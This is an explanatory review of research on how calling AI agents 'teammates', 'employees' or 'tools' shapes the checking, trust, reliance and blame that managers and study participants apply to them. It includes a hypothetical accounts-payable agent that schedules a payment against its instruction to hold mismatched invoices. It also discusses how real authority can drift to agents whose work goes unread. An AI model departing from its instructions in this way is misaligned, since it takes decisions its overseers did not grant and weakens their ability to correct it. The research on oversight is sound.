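# How presenting AI agents as teammates changes the discretion people grant and tolerate

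## What a role label is, and what it might change

Many companies now give office work to AI agents, software systems that can plan and carry out tasks with some independence. A role label is the word a company uses to introduce an AI system to the people who work with it, such as "tool", "assistant", "teammate" or "employee".

The same draft budget, with the same errors, can reach a finance manager under two such labels. In one introduction, the manager has produced the draft with "an AI tool", a recent addition to the office. In the other, the draft comes from ALEX-3, "your AI employee", which joined the team six months ago, reports to the manager and appears on the department's organisational chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) wrote both introductions for an experiment with managers in finance and human resources, reported in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*. The word "employee" carries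 no information about the figures, but it may change how carefully the manager checks them, how much authority the manager would give such a system, which departures from instructions the manager would tolerate, and who would be blamed for a wrong number.

### How vendors and employers present their agents

In February 2026 OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which companies build and run agents. OpenAI (2026) told customers they could use it to "hire AI coworkers" and promised "dependable teammates". It modelled the product on the way firms take on people, with onboarding, feedback, and an identity and permissions for each agent. In August CollectivIQ (2026), a much smaller vendor, announced AI teammates called Digital Direct Reports, after the office term for the people a manager supervises. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Anthropic and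 Google were among the firms that had released tools for managing teams of agents since April, and that vendors explicitly advertise many of these agents as digital colleagues.

Employers have adopted the vocabulary too. BNY's *AI In the Next Phase*, the American bank's account of its AI strategy from late 2025, lists over 100 "digital employees" with their own personas, credentials and supervisors. In a survey of 1,261 managers by Wiles and colleagues, 23% said they work in organisations that put AI agents on their organisation charts. The language revives a dispute over whether computers should be colleagues or tools, which Tong's *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces to the early 1960s.

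At BNY the title came with real powers. In July 2025, according to Fast Company's *A look at how this bank is leading the AI workforce revolution* (2025), the bank's AI workers had their own logins and could write patches for software weaknesses they found, but a human manager had to approve each patch before it was installed. The bank was still planning to give them email. By October, in Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025), the bank's chief executive, Robin Vince, described a digital employee as having an email address as well as a login, so that "it can essentially operate as a human would inside the environment".

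Suppose BNY's managers now check this work less closely than they would an ordinary program's output. The cause might be the title, the email address, or a good record over several months. Wiles and colleagues point out that organisations choose both the AI system and how they describe it, so a researcher who only observes them cannot separate the effects of the two. An experiment can separate them by holding the work fixed and changing the description.

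### Terms that are easy to confuse

Besides its label, ALEX-3 has a persona, which is everything that presents an agent as a person, including its name, job title, box on the chart, pronouns and tone. Labels and personas are both part of role presentation, which is what a company tells people about the AI's role. Role perception is what those people take the role to be. A manager can read "your AI employee" and still think of the agent as a tool like a spreadsheet. Perception can also change while the label stays the same. *Is it me or is it us* found that people saw a partly autonomous agent as more of a team member than an agent with no autonomy, but that a further increase in autonomy made no difference. Researchers who change the presentation therefore have to check whether perception changed with it.

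Discretion is the room to decide without asking, and discretion granted is how much of that room people give an agent before it acts. Wiles and colleagues describe an invented accounts-payable agent, Heath Ledger. On its own, it can ask whoever submitted an invoice for missing paperwork or put a routine invoice into the next payment run, but it cannot release any money until a manager signs. Suppose the agent has instructions to hold every invoice that does not match its purchase order, and it schedules one anyway because the amounts differ by four dollars. This is a deviation, an action or output that departs from what people told the agent to do or expected of it. Deviations can be for better or worse. This one may spare a supplier a pointless delay or help a fraudster who keeps the amounts small.

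Discretion tolerated means the departures from instructions that people let stand after the agent has acted. A manager who signs off on a payment that departs from instructions may have seen the mismatch and thought it trivial, or may have signed without looking. The payment goes through and the approval log looks the same in both cases, but only the manager who looked has judged the agent's conduct. Counting accepted deviations therefore can't distinguish leniency from inattention, so a study also has to find out what people noticed.

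Wiles and colleagues borrow a distinction from the economists Aghion and Tirole between formal authority, the right to approve, and real authority, the effective control that comes from initiative and information. A manager who still approves an agent's work but has stopped reading it keeps formal authority, while real authority has moved to the agent without anyone deciding to grant it.

Effective oversight is checking that would reveal an error if there were one. Long hours and many comments in the margin do not guarantee it. One direct measure is recall, the share of errors that a reviewer catches. Someone who finds two out of five errors has a recall of 40%. Researchers can calculate recall only when they know how many errors there are, so Wiles and colleagues built the errors into their documents. Escalation means asking for another person's review before signing off. A reviewer may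 escalate because they are careful and know the limits of their check, or because they would rather leave the reading to a colleague, so we can't tell whether a rise in escalation is good or bad without knowing what the reviewer had already caught. Even a willing reviewer needs the means to do the job, and *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report on AI agents by the research institute Data & Society, recommends that companies assign oversight only along with the time, training, authority and expertise that make intervention meaningful.

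Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is acting on what it produces. The review *Trust in automation* (2004) treats trust as a guide to reliance, especially when a system is too complex for people to understand completely. Other pressures also affect reliance. A manager with an hour left before a deadline may sign ALEX-3's budget despite having very little trust in the system, and a manager who trusts it may still check every line because the auditors insist. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

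Labels may also affect mind perception, the attribution of agency (planning, intending) or experience (feeling) to something. *What's in a Name?* (2026) studies whether the roles of teammate, support and tool affect people's acceptance of AI by changing mind perception. It also observes that the term "teammate" has spread faster than the evidence on its effects.

Blame is the fault people assign when something goes wrong, while accountability means having to answer for the result and possibly face sanctions. Human employees usually bear both, but an AI can be blamed without being accountable. One manager, asked whose fault an AI's mistake would be, told Wiles and colleagues that nobody was going to dock the system's bonus, but still placed the fault "on the technology". Wiles and colleagues call this gap an accountability wedge, in which managers may see the AI as responsible but only people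 and organisations can bear the consequences. The researchers also asked managers in their experiment whom they held "accountable" for the documents, but the answers are opinions about responsibility and are therefore evidence about blame.

### Why a word might matter at all

A job title might affect how people respond to software even when they know it is software. The best-known reason to expect this comes from the communication researcher Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford. *Computers Are Social Actors* (Nass, 1992) reported that experienced computer users judged machines by social rules, such as the rule that praise of others is more valid than praise of oneself. In a later experiment on politeness, students took a lesson from a desktop computer and then rated its performance. Students who gave their ratings on the same computer scored it 5.6 out of 10 on average, compared with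 4.5 for those who used an identical machine in another room, as if the first group were being polite to the computer. Nass and colleagues held that such responses are automatic, and that people make them even though they know a machine does not warrant them.

In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) then tried to turn a computer into a teammate. They had 56 students rank twelve objects by their usefulness for survival in a desert, discuss the objects with a computer, and rank them again. The computer's list rearranged each student's own list in the same way, so that everyone faced the same amount of disagreement. Half the students were told that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and the other half that they were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Within each group, half were told that they would receive the same evaluation as the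 computer, and the others that only their own work would count.

The shared evaluation affected all seven measures. Students whose result was tied to the computer's felt more like part of a team, thought its information was better, and moved their final rankings closer to its list. The team name had no significant effect on any of the measures.

This result counts against expecting much from the word "teammate" on its own. Nass and colleagues argued that their test was strong enough, since the same measures had clearly picked up the effect of shared evaluation. But with only 28 students on each side, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect of the name. Nass and colleagues also suggested that a team name might work only when it makes people feel that their results depend on one another. That fits research on human teams, since Johnson and Vera (2019) describe interdependence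 as the one idea that every model of teamwork shares. A manager who must answer for an agent's budget already depends on the agent's work, whatever the company calls the agent.

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants, where the original comparison had about 20. The average rating was 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology while it is new, and that the effect wears off. In a preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, people aged 43 to 51 still showed the effect but adults under 30 did not, which is consistent with this explanation. Heyselaar acknowledges a competing explanation, that participants today may assume all computers share their data and so may have been polite to both machines.

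This evidence doesn't settle how people respond to an agent that writes fluent memos and remembers last week's meeting. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) points out that the original experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules and kept no memory of the user. Modern agents give far stronger social cues, but people are also getting used to them very quickly. The 1990s work is a good reason to test role labels, but we can't predict the results from it.

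A label could also matter without triggering any social reflex, by telling people what kind of job they are doing. Wiles and colleagues argue that people who approve a tool's output feel they are signing their own work, as they would with figures from a spreadsheet, so they expect to verify it. Approving an employee's draft feels more like supervision, and mistakes seem to belong to whoever made them. Wiles and colleagues expected the label to have this effect mainly where the organisation backs it with a formal position, since managers elsewhere may dismiss it as empty words.

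In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, the psychologist Harris-Watson warns that calling an AI agent a teammate could backfire if employees take the label as a sign that the organisation values them less. Those employees might resist the agent, or refuse it discretion they would have given to a tool.

### Three comparisons, and the one that tests the label

Studies of AI teammates differ in what they compare, and results from one kind of comparison often do not carry over to another.

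Some studies keep the AI and its work the same but introduce it to one group as a teammate or employee and to another as a tool. The two budget introductions are a comparison of this kind. If the groups then behave differently, the introduction caused the difference.

Other studies compare an AI partner with a human one. Wiles and colleagues also did this, giving another group of managers the same documents from "Alex", a human employee with the same six months on the team and the same place on the chart. Comparing Alex with ALEX-3 shows whether managers supervise an AI employee as they would a person. It cannot show the effect of the title, because both have it. Any difference might come from beliefs about what humans and machines are good at, or from the fact that only Alex can lose a bonus.

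Other studies compare working with a partner to working alone, which changes the task itself. An inspector who knows that a robot has already examined a circuit board may look less carefully simply because the board has been checked once, and might do the same if the robot were called a "scanner". To isolate the label's effect, the researchers would need another group that receives identical help from something called a tool.

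So only the comparison between a teammate label and a tool label tests the label, and even then other details usually change with it. Unlike the tool, ALEX-3 has a name and a manager, and it has been in the office longer. In the tool version "you used an AI tool" to produce the draft, whereas in the employee version ALEX-3 produced it. Even without the word "employee", managers might well check their own draft more carefully than a subordinate's, or give some credit for six months without a serious failure. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole introduction, which is close to what companies do, but a firm that wants to drop the word "employee" and keep the name and the place on the org chart would learn little from it.

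## A robot coworker introduced as subordinate, peer or supervisor

In *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* (Hinds, Roberts and Jones, 2004), students worked with a robot that followed the same script throughout. Their written instructions differed only in whether they called the robot a subordinate, a peer or a supervisor. The experiment tests whether a robot colleague's rank matters. It can't show the effect of presenting a machine as a colleague rather than as equipment, because none of the titles was "tool". Companies now assign ranks to AI agents too. An "AI employee" that reports to a manager is a subordinate, while "teammate" suggests a peer.

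### The parts depot

The 292 students, aged 20.5 on average, each spent about 20 minutes collecting parts in a mock depot. They had four lists of parts to put into four bins. A partner named Chip knew which drawer held each part and carried the bins on a tray, but did not have the lists and could not take parts out of the drawers, so neither the student nor Chip could do the job alone.

A third of the students worked with a man called Chip, and the rest worked with a robot called Chip that had one of two outer coverings. One covering had a face, hair, a denim shirt and a baseball cap, and the other was an angular metal casing. Combining the three partners with the three ranks gave nine groups of 32 or 33 students. The man who played the human Chip also controlled the robot from the next room and spoke through it, without knowing which rank the student had read. Of the students who worked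 with a robot, 42 (21.5%) suspected something like this, but leaving them out did not change the pattern of results.

The differences in human likeness and rank between the groups were both fairly mild. In a pilot test with 94 people on a public plaza, the robots scored 3.69 and 2.90 on a seven-point scale of human likeness, so even the more humanlike one, which wore a baseball cap, fell below the midpoint. Both spoke with the same human voice. Students rated their own leadership in the task at 4.54 out of 7 with a subordinate robot, 4.36 with a peer and 3.58 with a supervisor. They clearly noticed the "supervisor" label but made little distinction between "subordinate" and "peer".

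Hinds and colleagues built five anomalies into the task so that students would have to decide whether to consult the robot, Chip. In one, the list called for twelve bright green connectors, but the drawer held eleven. A student working with the metal robot asked whether a dark green one would do and, when the robot said yes, departed from the list and put it in the bin. In another, Chip seemed to misunderstand and sent the student to the wrong drawer. At the end, the experimenter brought in a handwritten score sheet with marks from 72% to 100% for the four bins. Every student received the same marks, so each had some success and some failure to explain.

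### Measuring reliance and responsibility

To measure reliance, a coder watched the videotapes for moments when something had gone wrong, Chip had better information and the student did not ask for it. The fewer such moments, the higher the student's score on a scale from 1 to 5. A second coder scored a tenth of the tapes and largely agreed. The measure suits the main worry of Hinds and colleagues, that people would rely on robots too little, because consulting Chip was sensible in those moments. It cannot detect the opposite mistake of accepting an answer the student should have checked.

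The other measures came from a questionnaire that students filled in after seeing their scores. Five questions were about how responsible they felt, for example whether it was their job to perform well and whether the result was out of their hands. Four were about who deserved credit for the successes, and two were about how much the partner was to blame for the errors. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility*, a 2026 set of experiments on blame, uses questions partly adapted from this study.

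In the credit and blame questions, Hinds and colleagues replaced the word "partner" with the coworker's assigned rank. A student with a robot supervisor, for example, was asked whether "my supervisor" was to blame. Any effect of rank on blame may therefore come partly from the wording of the question, not just from how the student saw the robot during the task.

### What appearance and rank changed

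Students relied somewhat more on the human Chip than on the robots (4.73 against 4.50), but felt equally responsible with either. The difference in reliance between the human-like robot (4.60) and the metal one (4.42) was not significant (p = .18, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time). Students felt more responsible with the metal robot than with the human-like one (5.02 against 4.64 out of 7, p = .01). They also gave the metal robot less credit (4.13 against 4.50), but blamed the two about equally.

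The effects of rank were quite different. These are the averages for the two robots together:

| Robot's rank | Reliance on robot (1–5) | Own responsibility (1–7) | Credit to robot (1–7) | Blame on robot (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subordinate | 4.51 | 4.94 | 4.47 | 3.13 |
| Peer | 4.60 | 4.80 | 4.39 | 3.07 |
| Supervisor | 4.41 | 4.74 | 4.08 | 3.83 |
| p, supervisor against the other two | .29 | .42 | .01 | < .001 |

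Hinds and colleagues had predicted that students would defer to a robot supervisor and feel less responsible themselves, but neither effect was significant. Students did give the supervisor less credit and about 0.7 points more blame, though the blame stayed just below the midpoint of the scale. As with the "blue team" in the 1990s, a word in the instructions had no clear effect on what people did, but here it affected whom they blamed afterwards.

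Hinds and colleagues suggest that students saw the supervisor as undeserving, like the boss in a Dilbert cartoon, because the task gave it little chance to show skill. Chip carried a tray and answered questions while the student read out the list, which is not what a supervisor usually does. The result may also not be specific to robots, since students blamed the human Chip slightly more as a supervisor (3.50) than as a peer (3.12) or a subordinate (3.20). *With great(er) power comes great(er) responsibility* (2023) found that hierarchy affects how people in five countries, including China, Germany and the United States, assign blame to two people who make a decision together.

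Hinds and colleagues also expected students to feel most responsible when the robot looked like a machine and was introduced as a subordinate. That group did have the highest average, 5.24, compared with 4.92 for the machine-like peer and 4.88 for the machine-like supervisor. With the human-like robot, rank made almost no difference (4.62 for the subordinate, 4.68 for the peer and 4.60 for the supervisor). The machine-like subordinate differed significantly from the other five robot groups combined (p = .01). But three of those five groups had the human-like robot, with which students felt less responsible at every rank, so this comparison mixes the effects of title and appearance. Among the machine-like robots alone, the subordinate's average was about a third of a point higher than the others, with some 30 students per group. This is weak evidence that calling a machine a subordinate makes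 people feel more responsible.

### Relying on a partner and still feeling responsible

In this experiment, how much people relied on their partner had almost no linear relationship with how responsible they felt for the job (a correlation of −.06).

Hinds and colleagues had argued beforehand that a person could rely on a machine without giving up responsibility, and gave the example of a spell checker. A writer can trust it to catch "thier" and still be responsible for choosing between "there" and "their". *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) distinguishes role responsibility, the duties a person is accountable for, from causal responsibility, the person's actual influence on the outcome. A student who asks Chip about every missing part has less influence on the outcome but the same duty to fill the order. Three of the five questions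 on responsibility were about duty or ownership, so it makes sense that the scores did not fall as reliance rose.

The correlation may be misleadingly low, though. The task was easy and little was at stake, and reliance averaged 4.58 out of 5, which left little variation to correlate with anything. With about 280 students, the result is compatible with a true correlation between roughly −.18 and .06 for this task, but the correlation could be stronger in work where people differ more in how much they rely on a partner. Students who felt more responsible did give their partners less credit (−.30) and less blame (−.15).

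Even so, one measure can't substitute for the other, because a manager who sincerely feels responsible for an agent's budget may still accept every figure in it.

### When a machine-like appearance might help

Hinds and colleagues recommend machine-like robots when the robot is likely to be unreliable or poorly equipped for the task, or when people need to feel personally responsible. They consider human-like robots suitable when people have to delegate and complacency is not a major concern. They assume, based on earlier research on organisations, that people who feel responsible are more diligent.

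The experiment only partly supports that argument. Students felt more responsible with the metal robot, but nobody measured whether they checked its answers more carefully. They asked it an average of 3.45 factual questions, compared with 2.58 for the human-like robot, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .26).

*What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023) came closer to testing the advice, because its robot made mistakes that people could catch. The robot, a plain mechanical arm, passed people ingredients in a pretend kitchen and handed over a wrong one once in each of two recipes, such as a mushroom instead of a sausage. When the arm acted as a subordinate, nobody cooked with the wrong ingredient in 35 trials. When it acted as a supervisor, people did so in 9 of 30 trials. In four of those, they had not noticed the mistake. In the other five, they had pointed it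 out aloud, one asking "what if it is wrong", and then used the ingredient anyway. Trust ratings after the first recipe did not differ significantly between the two ranks, so they would not have revealed the problem.

A machine-like appearance was therefore not enough to make people reject an obvious error. But Karli and colleagues changed much more than the robot's title. As supervisor, the robot gave step-by-step instructions and chose when to pass each ingredient, while as subordinate it waited for requests and told people that it was still learning and needed supervision. People who have just asked for a sausage are well placed to notice that they have been handed a mushroom, whatever the robot's rank. Karli and colleagues also excluded five people who had not seen the supervisor robot as having authority. If all five had refused the wrong ingredient both times, the figure would still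 have been 9 out of 40.

Eight of the nine cases occurred in the first recipe. In the second, the arm announced each mistake three seconds after making it, which seems to have stopped people who were hesitating. They also had one recipe's experience by then, so the announcement may not be the only reason. Still, a warning about a particular error gives people something to act on, whereas a metal casing at most makes them feel more responsible in general.

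### Later experiments with rank

The closest repeat of the 2004 experiment is *Effect of relative status on responsibility attributions in human–robot collaboration* (Lei and Rau, 2021), in which 54 students chose product posters with a small humanoid robot as their subordinate, peer or supervisor. Students with a robot supervisor took credit for success and blamed the robot for failure, while the others accepted both the credit and the blame. This supports the earlier finding on blame. Students also felt less responsible as the robot's rank rose, a pattern that appeared in the 2004 averages but was not statistically significant. The link between rank and blame was stronger among students who more readily accepted hierarchy, so the same rank might have different effects in different workplaces.

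*Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less* (Gall and Stanton, 2024) used the blame questions from 2004 in an air-traffic game. The 31 players all held a two-star military rank and worked in turn with software agents that had one, two or three stars. Among agents with a human face and voice, players blamed the three-star agent 0.62 points more than the one-star agent on a seven-point scale. They were also more likely to accept the one-star agent's recommendations. But when asked whether each agent was a leader or a follower, players gave similar answers for every rank. The stars may have affected blame in some other way, but the experiment is poor evidence about agents that people see as superiors.

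Studies agree less on whether people follow a higher-ranking machine. Saunderson and Nejat (2021), in *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, found that a robot changed people's answers to memory and attention problems more effectively as a peer than as an authority figure. They suggest that people may not accept a robot's authority as legitimate, or may feel that it threatens their autonomy. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes the wider research on robot authority as mixed, and cites an experiment in which people with one human and one robot teammate were more influenced by whichever had authority. People in the kitchen experiment also complied more with a supervisor robot, but that robot ran the whole procedure. Control over the next step may matter more than job title, and an office agent can have that control even when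 the organisation chart lists it as a subordinate.

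## The same AI introduced as a teammate, a support or a tool

The experiments on rank never called the robot a tool, but a company that announces an "AI teammate" has usually chosen that label over the plainer "tool". Harris-Watson, the psychologist who warned in Purdue's article that the teammate label could backfire, worked with two colleagues to compare "teammate" and "tool" in *What's in a Name?*, published in June 2026. They also tested "support", a word that suits a human newcomer as well as software.

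They proposed that the label works through mind perception, meaning that people who hear "teammate" assume the AI can plan and perhaps feel, and are then more willing to accept it. Harris-Watson and colleagues expected perceived agency to increase acceptance because people who think an AI can manage tasks without much oversight will also expect it to save them effort. If "teammate" makes an AI more welcome in this way, it may do so partly by making checks seem less necessary, even though the label doesn't change what the system can do.

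### Workers who already see their AI as a teammate

Harris-Watson and colleagues first surveyed 751 employees in the United States who used AI at work at least weekly. Each employee thought of one AI system and rated how much they considered it a tool, a support and a teammate. The ratings were separate, so an employee could agree with all three.

The employees also rated the system's agency and capacity for experience, as well as its usefulness and ease of use, two standard measures in research on why people adopt technology. Other questions covered cognitive trust, which is a judgement that someone is competent and reliable, and affective trust, which is a sense that they care about you.

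Employees who saw their AI as a teammate attributed more agency and more feeling to it than those who saw it as a tool. Those who perceived more agency found the AI more useful and easier to use, and had more cognitive trust in it. Affective trust was associated with perceived feeling rather than perceived agency.

These are correlations, and the employees were describing different systems. Someone whose AI drafts whole reports may call it a teammate, believe it can plan, and rate it as very useful, while a colleague with a grammar checker does none of these. The survey did not record which kind of AI people had in mind, so differences between the systems could explain much of the pattern. People who are enthusiastic about AI may also rate any system highly on every question.

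### A newcomer joins the team

Harris-Watson and colleagues tested the effect of the label itself by asking students to imagine a newcomer joining their team at work. In the first of two experiments, 485 students read about either a person or an AI, introduced as either a "teammate" or a "support".

The students attributed much more mind to the person than to the AI. On seven-point scales, they gave the human newcomer 5.87 for agency and 5.91 for experience, and the AI 4.52 and 2.65. The label made no difference to how they saw the person. The AI scored 4.68 for agency when introduced as a teammate and 4.35 when introduced as a support, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .062). Its scores for experience, 2.73 and 2.56, did not differ significantly.

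Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that people have firmer expectations of a human newcomer than of an AI, so a label can do more to shape their first impression of the AI. If so, the label should matter most when a company announces its new agent, and less once employees have seen the agent's work.

In the second experiment, 505 students read about an AI described as a "teammate" or a "tool". With this sharper contrast, the teammate label significantly increased perceived agency and perceived experience.

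Both experiments excluded nearly half of their students (391 of 876 and 445 of 950) for failing attention or comprehension checks, such as a question about who had joined the team. The results therefore describe people who read the introduction closely, and many employees won't read an emailed software announcement that closely. The exclusions could also have biased the comparison if one version of the story led more students to fail.

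### How one label can push acceptance both ways

In the experiment with the tool label, students who read "teammate" perceived more agency in the AI, and students who perceived more agency rated it as more useful, easier to interact with and more appealing to work with. But among students who attributed the same amount of mind to the AI, those who had read "teammate" rated it lower than those who had read "tool", which Harris-Watson and colleagues had not expected.

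The analysis therefore splits the label's effect into an indirect effect, which runs through mind perception, and a direct effect, which is whatever remains. The two have opposite signs. Similarly, raising the price of a wine can attract buyers by suggesting quality, but it can also put them off because they have to pay more. Sales may barely change even though both effects are real.

These are the estimates for "teammate" compared with "tool", in points on the rating scales:

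| Rating of the AI | Effect through perceived agency | Direct effect | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | +0.10 | −0.27 | −0.17 |
| Ease of interaction | +0.09 | −0.42 | −0.33 |
| Intent to interact | +0.13 | −0.35 | −0.22 |

The sums leave out any effect through perceived feeling, so they only approximate the label's total effect. A comparison of the two groups that ignores mind perception found no significant difference on two of the three ratings. The exception was presumably ease of interaction, where the gap is widest. Calling the AI a teammate did not make students more willing to accept it overall, and may have made them slightly less willing. The claim that the label "may enhance acceptance via mind perception" covers only part of the label's effect.

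The estimates for trust are also indirect effects, not the label's total effect. The label increased cognitive trust by 0.15 points through perceived agency, and affective trust by 0.13 points through perceived feeling.

Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that the word "teammate" may have made students feel threatened or insecure about their jobs. They cite *The Purposeful Presentation of AI Teammates* (Flathmann, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that people can react badly to the term. But their experiment did not measure feelings of threat, and the students had little reason to feel threatened because they were reading about an imaginary job for course credit.

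The wording of the questions may also have contributed. In the experiment with "support", the label appeared in the rating items, so students judged whether they would find "the teammate" or "the support" flexible to interact with. The later experiment used the same adapted items. People may expect more flexibility from a teammate than from a tool, and so give the same AI a lower score when it is called a teammate. In that case the label would have changed the standard students applied without changing how they would treat the AI at work.

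### Why the split is less certain than the total

Students were randomly assigned to read "teammate" or "tool", so the two groups should have been similar at the start. A difference in their average ratings is therefore good evidence of the label's effect, apart from the problem of exclusions. But belief that the AI could plan was not randomly assigned, so students who believed it may have differed from the others in many ways, including how much they liked AI to begin with.

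Suppose two students both rate the AI's agency 5 out of 7. One read the label "teammate", which encouraged a high rating. The other read "tool" and still gave a 5, so that student is probably keener on AI in general, and keen students also tend to rate AI as useful. Comparing the two will make the teammate label appear to lower usefulness ratings, even if it has no direct negative effect on them.

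The same enthusiasm inflates the apparent benefit of perceived agency, because keen students score the AI highly on both agency and usefulness. The analysis can therefore overstate the positive and negative parts of the label's effect, though these errors cancel out in the total. For example, if agency had no influence on usefulness, the label's direct effect on usefulness would be about −0.17, the sum in the table, instead of −0.27.

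Another weakness is that students rated the AI's mind and their willingness to accept it in a single questionnaire, so the results don't show that the belief about its mind came first. A student might have credited the AI with good planning because they already liked the sound of it. In the experiment with "support", the analysis also found significant positive effects on acceptance through agency, although the label's own effect on agency was uncertain.

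A stronger test would change what people believe about an AI's mind and then observe how they respond. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) separated the idea that an AI acts autonomously from the idea that it can feel, and found that the idea that it can feel changed people's reactions more on average. A label that mainly suggests planning may therefore have different effects from one that suggests feelings.

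People do not always welcome an AI that seems to have more agency. Harris-Watson and colleagues cite earlier research in which residents of retirement homes were more likely to use a robot if they thought it had less agency. They suggest that people may want agency in an AI at work but not in their personal lives.

They recommend intermediate labels such as "support" or "assistant", which might bring some of the benefits of "teammate" without the risks. This is a reasonable guess, but neither experiment compared "support" with "tool". The evidence that "support" increases perceived agency comes from the survey, which did not assign labels, and from a comparison between two separate experiments.

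### When people ignore the label

In their experiments, Harris-Watson and colleagues did not ask the students whether they saw the AI as a teammate. A label might change how much agency people perceive in an AI without changing the role they give it. Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026) measured perceived role directly in *Working With AI* and found hardly any change.

Researchers asked 217 people in Germany to imagine a working day in recruitment or research. About 150 read about an AI, and the rest read about a human assistant. One version described the AI as a tool and the other as a teammate. The teammate version also said that the AI communicated and depended on the person's work, so the two versions differed in more than the label.

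Participants then placed the AI on a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate). The average was 27.7 after the tool version and 30.6 after the teammate version (p = .42), so both groups thought of the AI mainly as a tool. Separate ratings of how much it resembled a teammate were also close, at 2.56 and 2.68 out of 5.

The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. With 81 people in one group and 65 in the other, it could reliably detect only differences of almost half a standard deviation or more (the standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings vary). In the experiment with "support", the teammate label's effect on agency was closer to a quarter of a standard deviation. Hoffmann and colleagues would probably have missed an effect that small on perceived role.

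They suggest that the two descriptions may not have been different enough, or that reading about a colleague is a poor substitute for working with one. People may also already have firm beliefs about what an AI can be. A company announcing an AI as a teammate would face the same beliefs, although it could repeat the message for months and put the AI on the organisation chart.

Still, participants who rated the AI as more of a teammate reported much more team cohesion, the sense of belonging together and being willing to work towards shared goals. The correlation was very high (.80), but the two sets of questions overlap. Agreeing that "the AI and I together form a social unit" is close to saying that you have a good relationship with it, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the two scales may partly measure the same thing. Their analysis was also exploratory, since the hypotheses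 in the published paper differ from those they had registered in advance.

Ratings of the AI as a tool and as a teammate were only weakly negatively correlated (−.21), so people did not treat the roles as opposites. Someone can enjoy working with an AI as a partner and still think of it as a useful tool. An employee who happily calls an AI a "teammate" may therefore still see its output as something to verify.

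### Working with a live language model

In *Exploring Trust, Acceptance, and Behavioral Differences When Humans Collaborate*, Flathmann, McNeese and colleagues (2025) had 778 people work online with a commercially available language model, instead of asking students to imagine a newcomer they never see act. The participants and the model interacted in real time and depended on each other to do the work. The researchers presented the model to some participants as a tool and to others as a teammate.

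Participants trusted the model significantly more when it was introduced as a teammate, and the tone of their conversations with it was more positive, so the label affected behavior at least in how people wrote. The 1996 "blue team" experiment found no significant effect of a team name, but this study's sample of 778 was almost fourteen times as large. It could therefore detect much smaller effects, and the two results may be compatible. The gain in trust was statistically significant but not necessarily large.

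The participants' previous experience with AI also predicted how they saw their teammate. The label did not override what they had already learned about such systems, which fits the idea that labels matter most when people have little other information.

The live setting makes the result more realistic but harder to interpret. A language model responds to what people write, so a friendlier opening message may get a friendlier or fuller reply. The two groups started with the same model, but after a few exchanges they may have been reading different answers. Some of the extra trust could come from the better conversations that the label prompted. This may not matter to a company, since its employees would have those conversations too, but it means the study did not hold the AI's work fixed, as a study does when everyone reviews the same document.

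Higher trust is an improvement only if people trusted the model too little before. Flathmann and colleagues describe the teammate presentation as improving people's perceptions of AI, but a more favourable perception may be less accurate, because people learn nothing from the label about how often the model makes mistakes. If the model was equally reliable under both labels, at least one group had the wrong amount of trust in it.

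### Machines, tools and companions

People who see more of a mind in an AI do not always trust it more. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 470 adults in the United States who had no expertise in AI. About three quarters watched one of three videos about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the rest watched no video.

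Each video lasted less than five minutes and had the same narrator and similar graphics. The machine video explained that the models produce text by predicting the next word. The tool video described useful applications and gave tips. The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you". The experiment therefore changed the whole message, not just the label. "Companion" also suggests friendship more than office work.

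Participants then rated how capable the models were of 40 mental activities, from remembering things to feeling tired. *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, the team's first report of the experiment, gives an average rating of 3.37 out of 7 after the companion video, compared with 2.90 after the tool video, 2.80 after the machine video and 2.89 with no video.

Some of this increase is unsurprising, because the companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, including having a personality. People who watched it rated the models about one point higher on those five than people who saw no video (5.12 against 4.13). But they also rated the models about 0.4 points higher on the other 35 capacities, so they had drawn conclusions beyond what the video told them.

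These ratings were almost the same with the tool video as with no video. Together with the low scores on Hoffmann and colleagues' scale from tool to teammate, this suggests that many people already think of AI as a tool. If so, calling a system a tool mostly confirms what they believe, and a difference between the labels comes mostly from the effect of calling it a "teammate" or "companion".

The companion video made people attribute more mind to the models, but average trust in the models' output was lower after it (4.31 out of 7) than after the tool video (4.77). In the live experiment, by contrast, the teammate label increased trust.

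The content of the videos may explain the difference. Practical tips give people a reason to think a system will work for them, whereas a promise of friendship gives them little reason to think its facts are right. A teammate, unlike a companion, is supposed to be good at the job. Whatever the explanation, a company can't assume that people will trust an AI more if it is presented as more human, or be more cautious if it is presented more plainly.

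### Doubting an answer and finding the error

A follow-up that Chen and colleagues ran nine months later with 604 people came closer to testing oversight. Participants watched one of the videos or none, then answered eight factual questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and Theta recommended one with an explanation.

Half of Theta's recommendations were wrong. Half of its explanations contradicted themselves, some for right recommendations and some for wrong ones. In one, Theta told people they could scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, and then that the government had completely banned diving there. A careful reader could notice the contradiction without knowing anything about Port Royal.

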